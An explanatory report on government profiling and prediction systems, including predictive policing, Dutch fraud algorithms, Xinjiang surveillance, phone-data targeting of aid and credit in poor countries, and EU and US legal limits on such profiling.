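The Markup's description of this as "slightly better than blindly throwing darts at a map" seems too harsh for robberies and assaults. Plainfield covers about six square miles, or roughly 465 of the larger boxes, and had about 0.22 reported robberies or assaults per shift. A box chosen at random would contain one about 0.05% of the time (0.22 / 465), so the software did about 12 times better. For burglary it did two or three times better. Random choice is a weak comparison, however, because any officer who works in a town learns where its crimes cluster.

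The software's greater weakness was that 99.4% of its robbery and assault warnings gave the wrong place or time. Plainfield's police said they had never used it to direct patrols, so the check measures its accuracy but not whether using it would have reduced crime. Saunders and colleagues describe two field experiments elsewhere. One, reported in a paper co-written by developers of such software, found less crime where the software chose the patrol areas, while the other found no reduction.

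A false prediction of crime in an area can also lead officers to stop residents for no good reason. The Markup found in 2021 that Geolitica's predictions in 38 places fell disproportionately on neighbourhoods with more low-income, Black and Latino residents. Geolitica closed at the end of 2023, and another police technology company hired its engineers.

### Fraud detection in the Netherlands

SyRI, short for Systeem Risico Indicatie, was a Dutch government system for detecting benefit and tax fraud. According to The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), it could combine 17 categories of data, including work, tax, housing, debts, education and health insurance status. The judges could hardly think of any personal data that the list left out.

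Agencies chose a neighbourhood and sent in their files, and a data-processing foundation replaced the names with codes. A program then gave points for warning signs, such as several people at one address claiming housing allowances for a different address. It flagged those whose total passed a threshold, and the foundation restored their identities so that government analysts could review the cases. The analysts sent the remaining names to the agencies as "risk reports", which the government could keep for two years, and nobody had to tell the people concerned.

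The government said that SyRI compared existing records for discrepancies and did not predict whether anyone would commit an offence. By that description, it inferred traits rather than forecasting behaviour. The court could not check the government's description because the government refused to reveal the warning signs or how they were scored, arguing that fraudsters would adapt.

In February 2020 the court struck down the rules on SyRI because they violated the right to respect for private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. It accepted that fraud was a serious problem and that the state could use new technology to fight it. But it found that nobody outside the government could verify the model, that no independent body reviewed each project in advance, and that the system might link fraud to poverty or an immigrant background. This last risk was greater because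 the government had used SyRI only in "problem districts". The court did not require evidence that SyRI caught fraudsters. Its ruling rests on secrecy and weak safeguards, so it would also apply to an accurate system.

There is little evidence that SyRI was accurate. In Capelle aan den IJssel, a town near Rotterdam, it produced 137 risk reports on individuals at 41 addresses. In December 2019 the state secretary for social affairs told the lower house of parliament that the reports had played no part in the investigations, because some data fields had been filled in wrongly (Tweede Kamer, 2019).

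The ministry had earlier given Braun a more favourable account for *High-Risk Citizens*, an article for the research group AlgorithmWatch. It said that 62 of 113 reports had turned out to involve no violation, which would mean a precision of 45%, and that €496,000 in benefits had been recovered or saved. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, unless the money came from investigations in the same project that did not rely on SyRI. AlgorithmWatch's *How Dutch activists got an invasive fraud detection algorithm banned* adds that only two of the first five projects were carried out, and that the newspaper de Volkskrant found that neither had detected any new fraud.

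The Dutch tax office ran a more damaging system. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) explains that the office used a model to score childcare benefit applications by their risk of being inaccurate. Dutch News' *Tax office algorithm led to racial profiling* (2021) reports that the model considered whether applicants had Dutch citizenship and gave higher scores to those who did not. Officials examined the high-scoring applications by hand, but the model did not show why it had flagged them.

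The Dutch tax office falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, most of them on low incomes, according to Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021). The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. Officials used a model to choose whom to examine, but harsh repayment rules ruined families by making many parents repay years of benefits because of small paperwork mistakes. A more accurate model would have spared some families the check, but the penalty would have been just as unfair to the rest.

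The Dutch data protection authority later fined the tax office twice. The first fine, of €2.75 million, was for using data on applicants' dual nationality (IAPP, *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros*). The second, of €3.7 million, was for a blacklist of 270,000 suspected fraudsters, many of them wrongly listed (AP, *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list*, 2022). Lighthouse Reports' *The Algorithm Addiction* found that the model from the childcare scandal had also flagged addresses for the government's neighbourhood fraud projects.

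### Lawful acts as warning signs in Xinjiang

Police in Xinjiang, a region of north-west China where many Uyghurs and other Muslims live, used a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform to look for people they considered untrustworthy, whereas Dutch officials sought people who had broken a rule. Human Rights Watch obtained a phone app that officers used to communicate with the platform, reverse-engineered it with the help of a security firm, and published the results in *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019).

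The app asked officers to record facts such as a person's height, blood type, car colour, electricity use and religious practice. It listed 36 types of people who deserved attention, including those who seldom used their front door, did not socialise with neighbours or enthusiastically collected money for a mosque. It also marked 51 internet tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp and software for private browsing. The platform could alert officers when someone used a phone registered to another person or left the area where they were registered to live. Officers questioned the people it flagged, some of whom were held in detention camps for "political education".

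According to leaked official documents published by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists in November 2019, the platform identified 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious in one week of June 2017. The authorities sent 15,683 of them to the camps and placed 706 in criminal detention.

Nobody could have tested the platform by waiting to see whether the people it flagged committed a crime, because the authorities treated the behaviour itself as the threat and detained people before any crime could occur. The platform's task was to identify people who did things such as using WhatsApp, and a more accurate version would have found more of them.

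### Good predictions with little benefit in Wisconsin

Since the early 2010s, Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System has scored schoolchildren on their risk of failing to graduate on time, so that teachers can help them. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) evaluated the system using almost a decade of data and found that its scores ranked pupils accurately by risk.

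The researchers then tested whether the warnings helped. Pupils whose scores fell just above the threshold for a "high risk" label were much like those just below it, so any difference in their graduation rates would probably come from the label. The warnings may have raised graduation by a few percent, but the researchers could not rule out zero effect.

They also found that dropout rates differ so much between schools and districts that the state could reach pupils at risk just as efficiently by directing help to the schools with the worst results. This requires no individual scores, so it avoids telling a teacher that a particular 12-year-old is likely to fail. The result depends on inequality between schools, and individual scores would be more useful where every school had the same dropout rate.

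### Recent projects in Britain and the United States

In April 2025 the campaign group Statewatch published documents it had obtained about a British project, first called the Homicide Prediction Project, to identify people likely to kill. The Ministry of Justice was working with police data on between 100,000 and 500,000 people. The documents listed data such as a person's age when they first became a victim of crime or first had contact with the police, as well as health information, including mental illness, addiction, self-harm and disability, which was expected to have significant predictive power.

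The ministry told The Guardian that the project was only research and used data only on convicted offenders, to improve existing assessments of people on probation. Statewatch read the documents as showing that the project also used data on people with no convictions. Britain's probation service already scores offenders' risk, so the new data might improve a judgement officials have to make anyway. But few convicted offenders ever kill anyone, so even a good model would mostly flag people who never will. The European Union's AI law bans some crime predictions based only on profiling, but Britain is not a member.

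American immigration officials mainly need to know who people are and where they are, which is closer to re-identification than to forecasting. In April 2025 Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) gave the software company Palantir a contract worth about $30 million for a system called ImmigrationOS. The contract documents describe tools to help officials choose whom to arrest and track who has left the country.

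ICE has also sought data that other agencies collected for different purposes. The Associated Press reported in July 2025 that ICE would gain access to data on 79 million people enrolled in Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes. ICE also asked the tax authority for the addresses of about 1.3 million people and received about 47,000. In November 2025 a federal judge in Washington ruled that the tax authority had broken the law by handing them over. In January 2026 the technology site 404 Media described a Palantir tool called ELITE, which shows potential targets on a map and gives a confidence score for each person's address. A wrong address could send armed officers to a stranger's home. ICE could also find people through addresses they gave the government to pay taxes or see a doctor.

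### Should predictions decide what happens to people?

In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor, Barocas and Narayanan (2023) argue against using machine learning to predict a person's future and then basing a decision about that person on the prediction. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, then studied eight important applications in detail, including tools that assess defendants before trial. They conclude that systems of this kind do not deliver the accuracy, fairness and efficiency their developers claim.

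Part of their argument is that life outcomes are hard to predict, as the contests on grades and births showed, and that a model's training data rarely match the people it is later used to assess. Developers also often cannot measure the outcome they care about, so they use a substitute, such as arrests in place of crimes. Chicago's scores had this flaw, since a wrongful arrest raised a person's score as much as a justified one.

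Other objections would apply even to a model that predicted well. An accurate prediction does not show which action would help, as Wisconsin's schools discovered. People can also change their behaviour to suit the score. A defendant cannot challenge a prediction that she will commit a crime next year with evidence about what happened, as she could an accusation. Wang and colleagues argue that changing the models would not easily fix these problems, and that developers should have to justify a tool before anyone uses it.

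Defenders of prediction reply that people already make such decisions, often badly. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues studied arrests in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Under New York law, judges deciding whether to jail a defendant before trial were supposed to consider only whether the defendant would return to court. The researchers trained a model to predict this from the defendant's age, current charge and criminal record. Judges had released almost half of the 1% of defendants the model rated most likely to miss court.

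Nobody knows whether a jailed defendant would have returned to court, which makes it difficult to compare a model's decisions with a judge's. The economists relied on courts assigning cases to judges more or less at random, which meant that lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80. The behaviour of the lenient judge's 90 is known, so the economists can treat the ten the model rates riskiest as jailed and compare the remaining 80 with the strict judge's 80.

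"Human Decisions and Machine Predictions", a 2018 study of bail decisions in New York City, estimated that following a model's predictions could cut missed court dates by up to 24.7% while jailing the same number of people, or cut the number of people in jail by up to 41.9% with no more missed court dates. The model could do this while jailing a smaller share of Black and Hispanic defendants.

These are simulated results, and real judges do not always follow a score. Stevenson (2018), in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, studied Kentucky after it required judges to consider such scores. The share of defendants released rose only slightly, and the effect faded as judges returned to their old habits. Wang and colleagues would add that there are ways to reduce missed court dates other than predicting them. In New York, Fishbane, Ouss and Shah (2020) found that redesigning the court summons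 form and sending text message reminders cut missed appearances by 13–21%. They studied only minor offences, so reminders may work less well for the defendants whom judges consider jailing.

The reply is strongest when a model replaces a prediction that an official must make anyway. A judge deciding on bail has to predict whether a defendant will return to court, so a more accurate tool may send fewer people to jail. The reply gives less support to a system like Chicago's, which gave the police a new reason to visit people about whom no official had been making a decision. The alternative was to leave those people alone, so the system's defenders have to justify the visits themselves, not just show that the tool predicts better than a judge.

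### Harm from wrong predictions and from correct ones

Wrong predictions harmed the Dutch parents accused of fraud, and could have harmed the people of Plainfield if patrols had followed the software. Agencies can reduce this kind of harm with better data, independent tests, a chance to appeal, and a mild response to a flag, such as an offer of help.

Remedies such as correcting records and allowing appeals do much less for people harmed by correct predictions. Xinjiang's police could have removed every error from their records and still detained people for praying or using a banned app. Appeals would only have confirmed that the records were right. Protecting people in such cases requires rules on what the state may punish, which data it may combine and what it may use them for. Several of the most troubling systems were intended to help. Chicago began with a list of people in danger, and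 Britain's project draws on records of self-harm that people may have disclosed to get treatment.

Correct predictions can also harm people the system never flags. If taxpayers expect immigration officers to see their addresses, some may stop filing returns, and patients may avoid clinics for the same reason. The Hague District Court similarly warned in the SyRI case that citizens who do not trust the government to protect their privacy will be less willing to give it their data.

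## Trials of phone data for aid and credit in low-income countries

Governments of poor countries often have too few records to work out who needs help. Most of their citizens work informally or grow their own food, so the government has no record of what they earn. *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2022) reports that only half of the poorest countries had completed a census in the previous ten years.

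The usual remedy is a proxy means test. Interviewers visit each household and note things they can check, such as the roof material and the number of children, and a formula turns this information into an estimate of what the household consumes. Visiting millions of homes is slow and expensive.

Phone companies already hold records on most households. Their logs cover calls, texts and locations, and often purchases of phone credit and money sent by phone, but not what people said. *Expanding Perspectives on Data Privacy* (2024) gives examples of operators sharing such logs to map poverty in Guatemala, track movement after a disaster in Nepal and predict the spread of disease in Kenya.

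### Estimating wealth in Rwanda

For *Predicting poverty and wealth from mobile phone metadata* (2015), Blumenstock, Cadamuro and On phoned a random sample of 856 subscribers to Rwanda's largest network. They asked each person roughly 75 questions about housing and possessions, combined the answers into a wealth score and, with the person's consent, matched the score to their phone log. A program turned the logs into several thousand measures, such as the timing of calls and the distances people travelled, and a statistical method discarded those that did not help predict wealth.

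Predicted and actual scores correlated at 0.68 on held-out people. The predictions therefore account for 46% of the variance in actual scores and, if the two sets of scores are jointly normal, put 74% of people on the correct side of the average. The AUC was 0.81 for identifying the poorest quarter and 0.72 for the poorest 5%.

The researchers then used the model to estimate the wealth of the network's other 1.5 million subscribers. They could not check these estimates individually, but the averages for Rwanda's 30 districts correlated at 0.92 with a government survey of 12,792 households. Averages are more accurate than individual estimates because the model overestimates some people's wealth and underestimates others', and many of these errors cancel out. A ministry could therefore rely on the model far more for choosing between districts than between two neighbours. The phone survey cost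 $12,000 and took four weeks, while a typical national household survey costs over $1 million and takes 12 to 18 months.

### Cash payments in Togo

Togo, a West African country of about 8 million people, used this method to decide who received money. In April 2020 its government launched Novissi, a cash programme for people who had lost work in the COVID-19 lockdown. Applicants dialled a number on any phone and entered their voter registration details. They received about $20 a month through their phone company, so nobody had to meet an official. The first phase paid about 510,000 informal workers in and around Lomé, the capital.

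The government then wanted to work with the charity GiveDirectly to reach poor people in the countryside, but could afford to pay only 29% of those who registered. It had no register of household incomes, and its voter list did not show who was poor. Aiken and colleagues helped it choose whom to pay in two steps. They first used wealth estimates from satellite images to find the 100 poorest of Togo's 397 cantons, the country's smallest administrative areas.

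For the second step, they surveyed 8,915 phone subscribers in September 2020 and gave each a proxy means score. They then trained a model to predict these scores from roughly 1,000 measures of phone use, and the places people called from mattered most. Its predictions had a correlation of only 0.41 with the survey scores. The model scored every subscriber in the country, and the programme paid the registered people with the lowest scores in the 100 cantons. GiveDirectly's *Study: AI targeting helped us reach more people in poverty* reports that the programme paid over 138,500 people.

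Aiken and colleagues report that the phone model reduced exclusion errors, meaning poor people wrongly left out, by 4–21% compared with paying everyone in the poorest areas. Compared with methods that need a full register of households, it increased them by 9–35%. These are relative changes. The table shows what they mean for 1,000 people who belong to the poorest 29%:

| Way of choosing | Reached, rural programme | Reached, simulated national programme |
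|---|---|---|
| Phone model | 470 | 500 |
| Everyone in the poorest prefectures (40 large districts) | 390 | 450 |
| Everyone in the poorest cantons | 330 | 480 |
| Informal workers, the original rule | 220 | 240 |
| List of possessions, from a full register | Not comparable | 540 |
| Proxy means test, from a full register | Not tested | 630 |
| Random choice | 300 | 290 |

In the countryside, the phone model missed 530 of the 1,000, compared with 670 for choosing whole cantons, which is the 21% reduction. In the national simulation, the model missed 500, only 4% fewer than the canton method's 520 and 35% more than the 370 a proxy means test would have missed. The register did not exist, and the researchers built and tested their proxy means test on the same survey, so a real test would probably have done somewhat worse.

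The programme had exactly enough payments for the poorest 29%, so for each person it missed in that group, someone outside the group was paid. Most of those recipients were probably poor too, since 76% of people in the rural survey lived below the international poverty line of $1.90 a day. The rural figures also compare one estimate with another, because the proxy means scores used as the true measure of poverty explained only 48% of the variation in consumption.

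When the researchers used a model or phone logs that were about 18 months old, precision fell by 5 to 7 percentage points, which removed most of the method's advantage over choosing recipients by area.

### People the programme never reached

The phone model could select only from people who had registered. In rural Togo in 2018–19, 71% of men owned a phone, but only 33% of women did. People without a phone could use their own SIM card in a borrowed one, but the programme could not pay anyone who had no access to a phone, however it selected recipients.

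If 1,000 poor voters in the 100 cantons had behaved like everyone else there, about 400 would have tried to register, and 290 would have succeeded, after four attempts on average. About 27% of the SIM cards that people registered had no recent calls or texts, so the model could not score them, leaving about 210 people. Aiken and colleagues found that the model identified 61% of the poor among people who had registered, or about 130 of the 210. Even a perfect model would have reached only 210 of the 1,000, so more help with registration could have reached more poor people than a better algorithm.

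Aiken and colleagues also found that the model was no more likely to miss poor women than poor men. But they tested this only on heads of household whose phone numbers matched the logs, so the result doesn't cover the rural women who had no phone.

### Choosing among the poor

Programmes for the very poor often operate in places where nearly everyone is poor, which makes it harder to tell who is poorest. *Program Targeting with Machine Learning and Mobile Phone Data* (Aiken, Bedoya and colleagues, 2022) tested the method on 535 households with phones in some of the poorest villages of Balkh, a province of Afghanistan. The government had already chosen which households to help. Villagers ranked their neighbours by wealth, and officials then visited the poorest and checked criteria such as owning little land. The researchers measured how well each kind of data could reproduce those choices.

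Phone logs identified 42% of the households the government had classed as ultra-poor, compared with 49% for a list of possessions, 45% for a consumption survey and 27% for random selection. Combining all three data sources gave the most accurate predictions, with an AUC of 0.78, compared with 0.68 for phone logs alone.

How the programme treated households without phones mattered as much as which data it used. About 16% of households in these villages had no phone. The phone method was nearly as good as the surveys if the programme served these households first, but little better than random choice if it served them last, because the poorest were the least likely to own a phone. However, serving them first could tempt families to hide their phones, and it would not work where people lack phones for reasons other than poverty.

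A trial in Bangladesh gave a less favourable result. For Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection*, researchers worked with GiveDirectly on a programme that paid about $300 each to 22,000 households in the southern district of Cox's Bazar. They measured the consumption of 5,006 households in detail, then tested how many of the poorest 21% each method would find:

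| Method | Poor households found, out of 1,000 | Cost per household screened |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy means test | 520 | $1.25 |
| Phone model | 320 | Almost nothing |
| Neighbours choosing together at a meeting | 260 | $2.33 |
| Random choice | 210 | Nothing |

Neighbours may have done poorly partly because they were judging something other than consumption. They were more likely to choose widows and widowers, whose difficulties a spending survey can miss. The phone model ranked the 4% of households without phones last, but in this district those households were no poorer than the rest.

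The researchers then weighed accuracy against cost, assuming that an extra dollar is worth eight times as much to someone who consumes half as much. On that basis, the proxy means test was better for this programme. Screening by phone would have left an extra $7 for each recipient, too little to make up for choosing the wrong people more often.

The phone model can be the better choice when a programme has to screen many people with little money. Visiting all 41 million households in Bangladesh at $1.25 each would cost about $51 million, half the budget of a $100 million programme. Aiken and colleagues estimate that, at that cost per visit, the phone model is the better choice in Bangladesh when the budget is below $4 per household screened. If visits cost a more typical $4 each, the limit rises to $15. In Togo, where the phone model was more accurate, the equivalent limits were $31 and $51.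 They estimate that the phone model would be the best choice for up to 30% of countries' social assistance programmes.

### Wealth is easier to see than hardship

Aiken, Blumenstock and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Well-Being with Mobile Phone Data*, ran the same tests in four countries and found large differences in how well phone logs predicted a household's possessions:

| Country | People studied | r | Share of differences explained |
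|---|---|---|---|
| Togo | 4,345, nationwide | 0.59 | 35% |
| Côte d'Ivoire | 773, nationwide | 0.44 | 19% |
| Malawi | 5,469, five largest cities | 0.42 | 18% |
| Afghanistan | 528, villages in one province | 0.20 | 4% |

Correlations were highest in the two nationwide samples, partly because a model gains a lot from telling city people from villagers. Among rural people alone in Togo and Côte d'Ivoire, the correlations fell to between 0.32 and 0.37. The phone model's lead over choosing recipients by area was still largest in the Togolese countryside. Every method gets worse among people who are alike, but choosing by area gets worse faster.

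Phone logs were much worse at predicting current hardship. Across the four countries, the correlation was at most 0.17 for food security and 0.03 for income. Phone habits seem to reflect what a family has built up over years, but emergency programmes often need to find people who have just lost their livelihoods.

The same weakness appeared when researchers used phone logs to measure whether Novissi had helped. A randomised trial covered 49,083 people, according to *Mobile Phone Data Compared to Household Surveys*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that specialises in such trials. In *Estimating Impact with Surveys versus Digital Traces* (2023), Aiken, Bellue and colleagues found from surveys that the payments improved people's food security and mental health. Estimates from phone data did not show similar gains, so a government that relied on them might have cancelled a programme that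 worked.

### Loans for people without a credit history

Lenders face a similar problem, since many people in poor countries have never had a bank account and so have no repayment record. Björkegren and Grissen (2019), in *Behavior Revealed in Mobile Phone Usage Predicts Credit Repayment*, studied a South American phone company that moved 7,068 customers from prepaid credit to monthly bills. The company wanted to learn who would pay, so it accepted people with bad credit records and people with none. This was an unusually good test, because lenders normally see repayment only from people they have already judged safe.

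About 11% of the customers defaulted. The researchers built about 5,500 measures from the calls and texts people had made before the switch, looking for signs of regular income or careful budgeting. Their models had AUCs of 0.61 to 0.76, compared with 0.51 to 0.57 for models that used credit bureau records. The bureau records were a weak baseline because only 16% of the customers had accounts with three or more lenders on file.

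Of the half of customers that credit bureau data rated safest, 97 in 1,000 would have defaulted. Choosing by phone data would have cut that to 83. Among people with no credit history but equally good phone scores, only 66 in 1,000 defaulted. Phone data can therefore identify reliable borrowers whom a bank would turn away for lack of records. It was less effective at identifying bad borrowers, since the riskiest fifth were 2.8 times as likely to default as the safest fifth.

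The test covered phone bills of about $30 a month, and the company could cut off anyone who failed to pay, so cash loans may turn out differently. The company also invited only customers who used their phones a good deal, so the results are weaker evidence about light users and no evidence about people without phones. Grissen worked for the credit-scoring firm that arranged access to the data. By 2018, 27% of Kenyans had taken out a digital loan, and many of the lenders used similar scores.

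### Changing phone habits to qualify

Once people know that their phone habits affect a loan or a payment, they have a reason to change them. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, assume that small changes are easy and large ones increasingly costly. In a simple version, a rule adds β to someone's reward for each extra call a week, and making d extra calls costs her c × d²/2. She does best by adding calls until the next one costs as much as it earns:

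d = β / c

If the reward for calls, β, is 10 and the difficulty of making more of them, c, is 5, a person makes two more calls a week. If texts earn the same reward but c is only 0.5, she sends 20 more texts. If everyone did this equally, the ranking of people would not change. The ranking becomes less accurate because people differ in whether they know the rule and can afford to act on it.

The researchers measured how hard it was to change particular phone habits by paying people in Kenya to change them, using an app that recorded their phone use. Participants found it easier to change the calls and texts they sent than the ones they received. The researchers then adjusted their models to allow for such changes and tested them on 1,557 people. Some could earn up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, if the app guessed from their phone use that they had a high income. Revealing the scoring rule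 reduced the accuracy of standard models by 23% on average, but reduced the accuracy of the adjusted models by only about 8%. A lender or agency could therefore explain its decisions to applicants without making the scores useless.

People in Togo had little chance to change their phone use to qualify for aid, because the model scored calls from March to September 2020 and rural registration began that November. A permanent programme would give people that chance. To look poorer, they might call relatives or clients less often, so the scoring itself could make their lives worse.

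### Who held the data and who decided

The five projects divided control in different ways:

| Project | Phone records | Model | Decision | People without phones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rwanda | Operator gave researchers anonymised logs | Researchers | None, research only | Not scored |
| Togo | Two operators gave logs to researchers, who replaced phone numbers with codes | Researchers | Government, with GiveDirectly | Could not receive money |
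| Afghanistan | One operator shared logs of people who had consented | Researchers | Government had already chosen, without phone data | Still eligible |
| Bangladesh | Four operators kept the raw logs and ran the researchers' code | Researchers | GiveDirectly, with the government | Ranked last in the test |
| South America | Phone company | Researchers, for a credit-scoring firm | Phone company | Not offered credit |

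In Togo, the researchers asked survey participants for consent before matching their answers to their phone records, but the model then scored every subscriber, including people who never applied. The matching experiments on phone records showed that replacing phone numbers with codes offers limited protection.

The households matched in the Afghan study had given consent. The study's funders included DARPA, the US military's research agency. Nothing suggests that DARPA received the phone logs, but villagers in a country at war might have wanted to know who was funding the study.

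The Bangladesh trial did the most to limit what each party could see. The researchers never saw the raw logs, and the operators never saw unencrypted survey answers. The operators' staff calculated 1,578 summary figures per phone number and stored the anonymised results on a government agency's isolated server. *Enabling Humanitarian Applications with Targeted Differential Privacy* (2024) goes further by applying differential privacy to such figures, and simulates Novissi's choice of recipients using only ten figures per subscriber. The added privacy would probably reduce accuracy somewhat, and a working programme must still link each score to a real person to pay them.

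### When aid organisations held sensitive data

During the 2014 Ebola outbreak in West Africa, researchers and aid organisations pressed governments and phone companies to release call records, hoping to track how people's movements spread the disease. Subscribers had no say in whether their records were released. Sean McDonald, a lawyer, argued in *Ebola: A Big Data Disaster* (2016) that releasing them carried serious legal risks and amounted to experimenting on people during a disaster. Ebola spreads through contact with the body fluids of the sick, and call records that locate a phone only to within several square kilometres cannot show who touched whom. The records may still help to predict which regions an epidemic will reach next, but that requires only totals of journeys between areas.

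The World Food Programme, the United Nations agency that feeds people in emergencies, drew criticism in February 2019 for a five-year, $45 million partnership with Palantir, which also supplies American immigration officials. The agency wanted software to make its deliveries more efficient. It said it would keep control of the data and that Palantir would have no access to information identifying recipients. Dozens of campaign groups and experts replied in an open letter that removing names would not be enough to protect recipients. They had no evidence of misuse but objected to the risk. Recipients who distrusted Palantir could not choose another supplier of food.

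Registering for aid carried a more direct danger for the Rohingya, a Muslim minority who fled a campaign of killing by Myanmar's army in 2017. Bangladesh and the UN refugee agency jointly registered them in the camps of Cox's Bazar, collecting photographs, thumbprints and family details, and issued cards that gave access to aid. Human Rights Watch reported in June 2021 that Bangladesh had passed the details of at least 830,000 refugees to Myanmar's government so that it could decide who might return. Of the 24 refugees Human Rights Watch interviewed, 23 said that staff had told them they needed to register to receive aid and had not mentioned Myanmar.

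The refugee agency disputed this, saying that staff had asked each family separately for permission to share its data with Myanmar and that refusing did not affect aid. Even so, a family that depends on the agency for food may not feel free to refuse. The danger came from the records being accurate, and no model was involved.

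## Legal limits on governments that profile people

A government that holds accurate records can harm people even if its models predict poorly, so the people it profiles depend on the law to limit what it may collect, combine and predict. The European Union bans some uses of profiling. American law mainly controls how agencies obtain data, but leaves a large gap for data they buy. China's data protection law covers state bodies but excuses them from important duties when those duties would hinder their work.

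### Banned predictions in the European Union

Two of the bans in the EU's 2024 AI Act limit how governments may profile people. The bans have applied since 2 February 2025.

The EU ban on social scoring covers AI systems that rate people over a period of time by their social behaviour or by their known, inferred or predicted characteristics. It applies only if the score leads to bad treatment in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from, or to bad treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to the behaviour. A tax office may therefore use tax records to choose which returns to check. The European Commission's guidelines from February 2025 give an example of a banned system, in which a welfare agency estimates the risk of fraud from facts with no apparent link to it, such as the nationality of someone's spouse. The ban also applies to private companies.

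The ban on crime prediction covers AI that assesses the risk that a person will commit an offence "based solely on the profiling of a natural person" or on their personality traits. Profiling means processing personal data automatically to evaluate something about a person. The Act's preamble says that facts such as nationality, place of birth, number of children, level of debt and type of car should never be enough by themselves. The ban exempts AI that helps a human assess whether someone was involved in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity.

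The word "solely" gives police considerable leeway, because a force can argue that it also weighed other evidence. The ban also doesn't cover every system that police have tried. It would not apply to the Chicago model that predicted who would be shot, because being shot is not an offence. The software in Plainfield predicted where crimes would happen, and the Commission's guidelines treat predictions about places as generally permitted. It is less clear whether the ban would cover Chicago's earlier scores. They relied on arrests, which are verifiable facts, but many of those arrests were unrelated to the violence the scores were supposed to predict.

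The Act defines AI as software that infers how to produce its results, so it may not cover a points system at all if officials wrote the rules by hand. SyRI, whose rules the Dutch government kept secret, could be one such system.

### What the 2026 amendment changed

The Act also classes many other tools for police, courts, border control and public benefits as "high-risk", including those that do not rely on profiling alone to predict reoffending. Agencies may use these tools, but developers must test them and document how they work, and staff must be able to overrule them. These duties were due to apply from August 2026.

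The EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems do not apply yet. An amendment in June 2026 postponed them to December 2027 for most of the systems that public agencies use. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), a press release, presents the amendment as a simplification that keeps the law's main provisions, and EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the member states gave final approval at the end of that month. The Act's bans on social scoring and crime prediction remain in force. The amendment also banned AI that makes child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, and these bans took effect on 2 December 2026.

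Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the amendment from the perspective of the companies and agencies that have to comply. She considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and argues that the EU has postponed them without reducing them. For people flagged by a benefits office, however, the delay means less protection, because until December 2027 a tool that stays just outside the bans faces few of the Act's other requirements, although data protection law still applies to it.

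Penalties are also weaker for governments than for companies. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the maximum fine for breaking the new bans as €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The older bans carry the same maximum. But each country decides whether its public bodies can be fined.

### The exclusion of national security

The EU AI Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a public agency or a private contractor operates it. An intelligence service may therefore build a system that would be illegal for a police force. If the police then use the same system for ordinary policing, the Act applies to them.

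How far EU limits on profiling reach depends heavily on what each government counts as national security, which the EU's treaties leave to its members. Governments may be tempted to put protest movements or irregular migration in that category. Intelligence services still have to respect the European Convention on Human Rights, which the Dutch court relied on when it struck down the rules on SyRI. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights ruled under the convention that Britain's bulk interception of communications had lacked adequate safeguards. But such cases take years, and people rarely learn that an intelligence service has profiled them.

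### American warrants and the data market

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, so investigators usually need a judge's warrant. From the 1970s, courts held that the amendment did not protect records a person had given to a third party, such as a bank or phone company.

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the US Supreme Court made an exception to the rule that the government needs no warrant for records a person has shared with a company. The FBI had obtained, without a warrant, 127 days of phone records showing 12,898 locations for Timothy Carpenter, a robbery suspect. The Court ruled that investigators need a warrant to make a phone company hand over seven days or more of such data, because it reveals so much about a person's life.

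In June 2026 the Court went further in *Chatrie v. United States*. Police investigating a robbery in Virginia had ordered Google to list the phones within 150 metres of the building during one hour. Google gave them records of 19 accounts without names, and they narrowed the list and asked who owned three. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* explains that the Court extended *Carpenter*'s reasoning to short periods, since even one trip can reveal a visit to a psychiatrist, an abortion clinic or a political rally.

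Both rulings are about forcing a company to hand over data. Agencies say they don't need a warrant when a company sells the data willingly.

| How an agency gets the records | Court approval |
|---|---|
| Orders a phone company to hand over a week of someone's locations | Warrant (*Carpenter*) |
| Orders a company to hand over an hour of someone's locations | Warrant (*Chatrie*) |
| Buys location data from a broker | None, according to the agencies |
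| Collects a foreigner's messages, including those exchanged with Americans, under Section 702 | Yearly approval of the programme, no individual warrants |

A separate federal law stops phone companies from giving customers' records to the government without legal process, but it generally does not cover brokers who buy similar data from apps.

The Pentagon has bought such data on a large scale. Just Security cites reports that US Special Operations Command bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads, and that several branches of the military bought access to a database of internet traffic that grows by over 100 billion records a day. The Defense Intelligence Agency has bought location data from phones, including some in the United States. The agency told Congress in 2021 that its staff needed special permission to search the US data and had received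 it five times in two and a half years. This suggests some restraint, although the agency set the rule itself.

Defenders of the purchases argue that nobody is forced to do anything, and that it would be odd to bar American agencies from buying what advertisers and foreign governments can buy. This argument is weaker from the point of view of the person whose data is sold, who probably agreed to share her location with a weather app but had no say in who bought it afterwards. Brokers often leave out names, but this gives her little protection, since a few times and places can be enough to single someone out.

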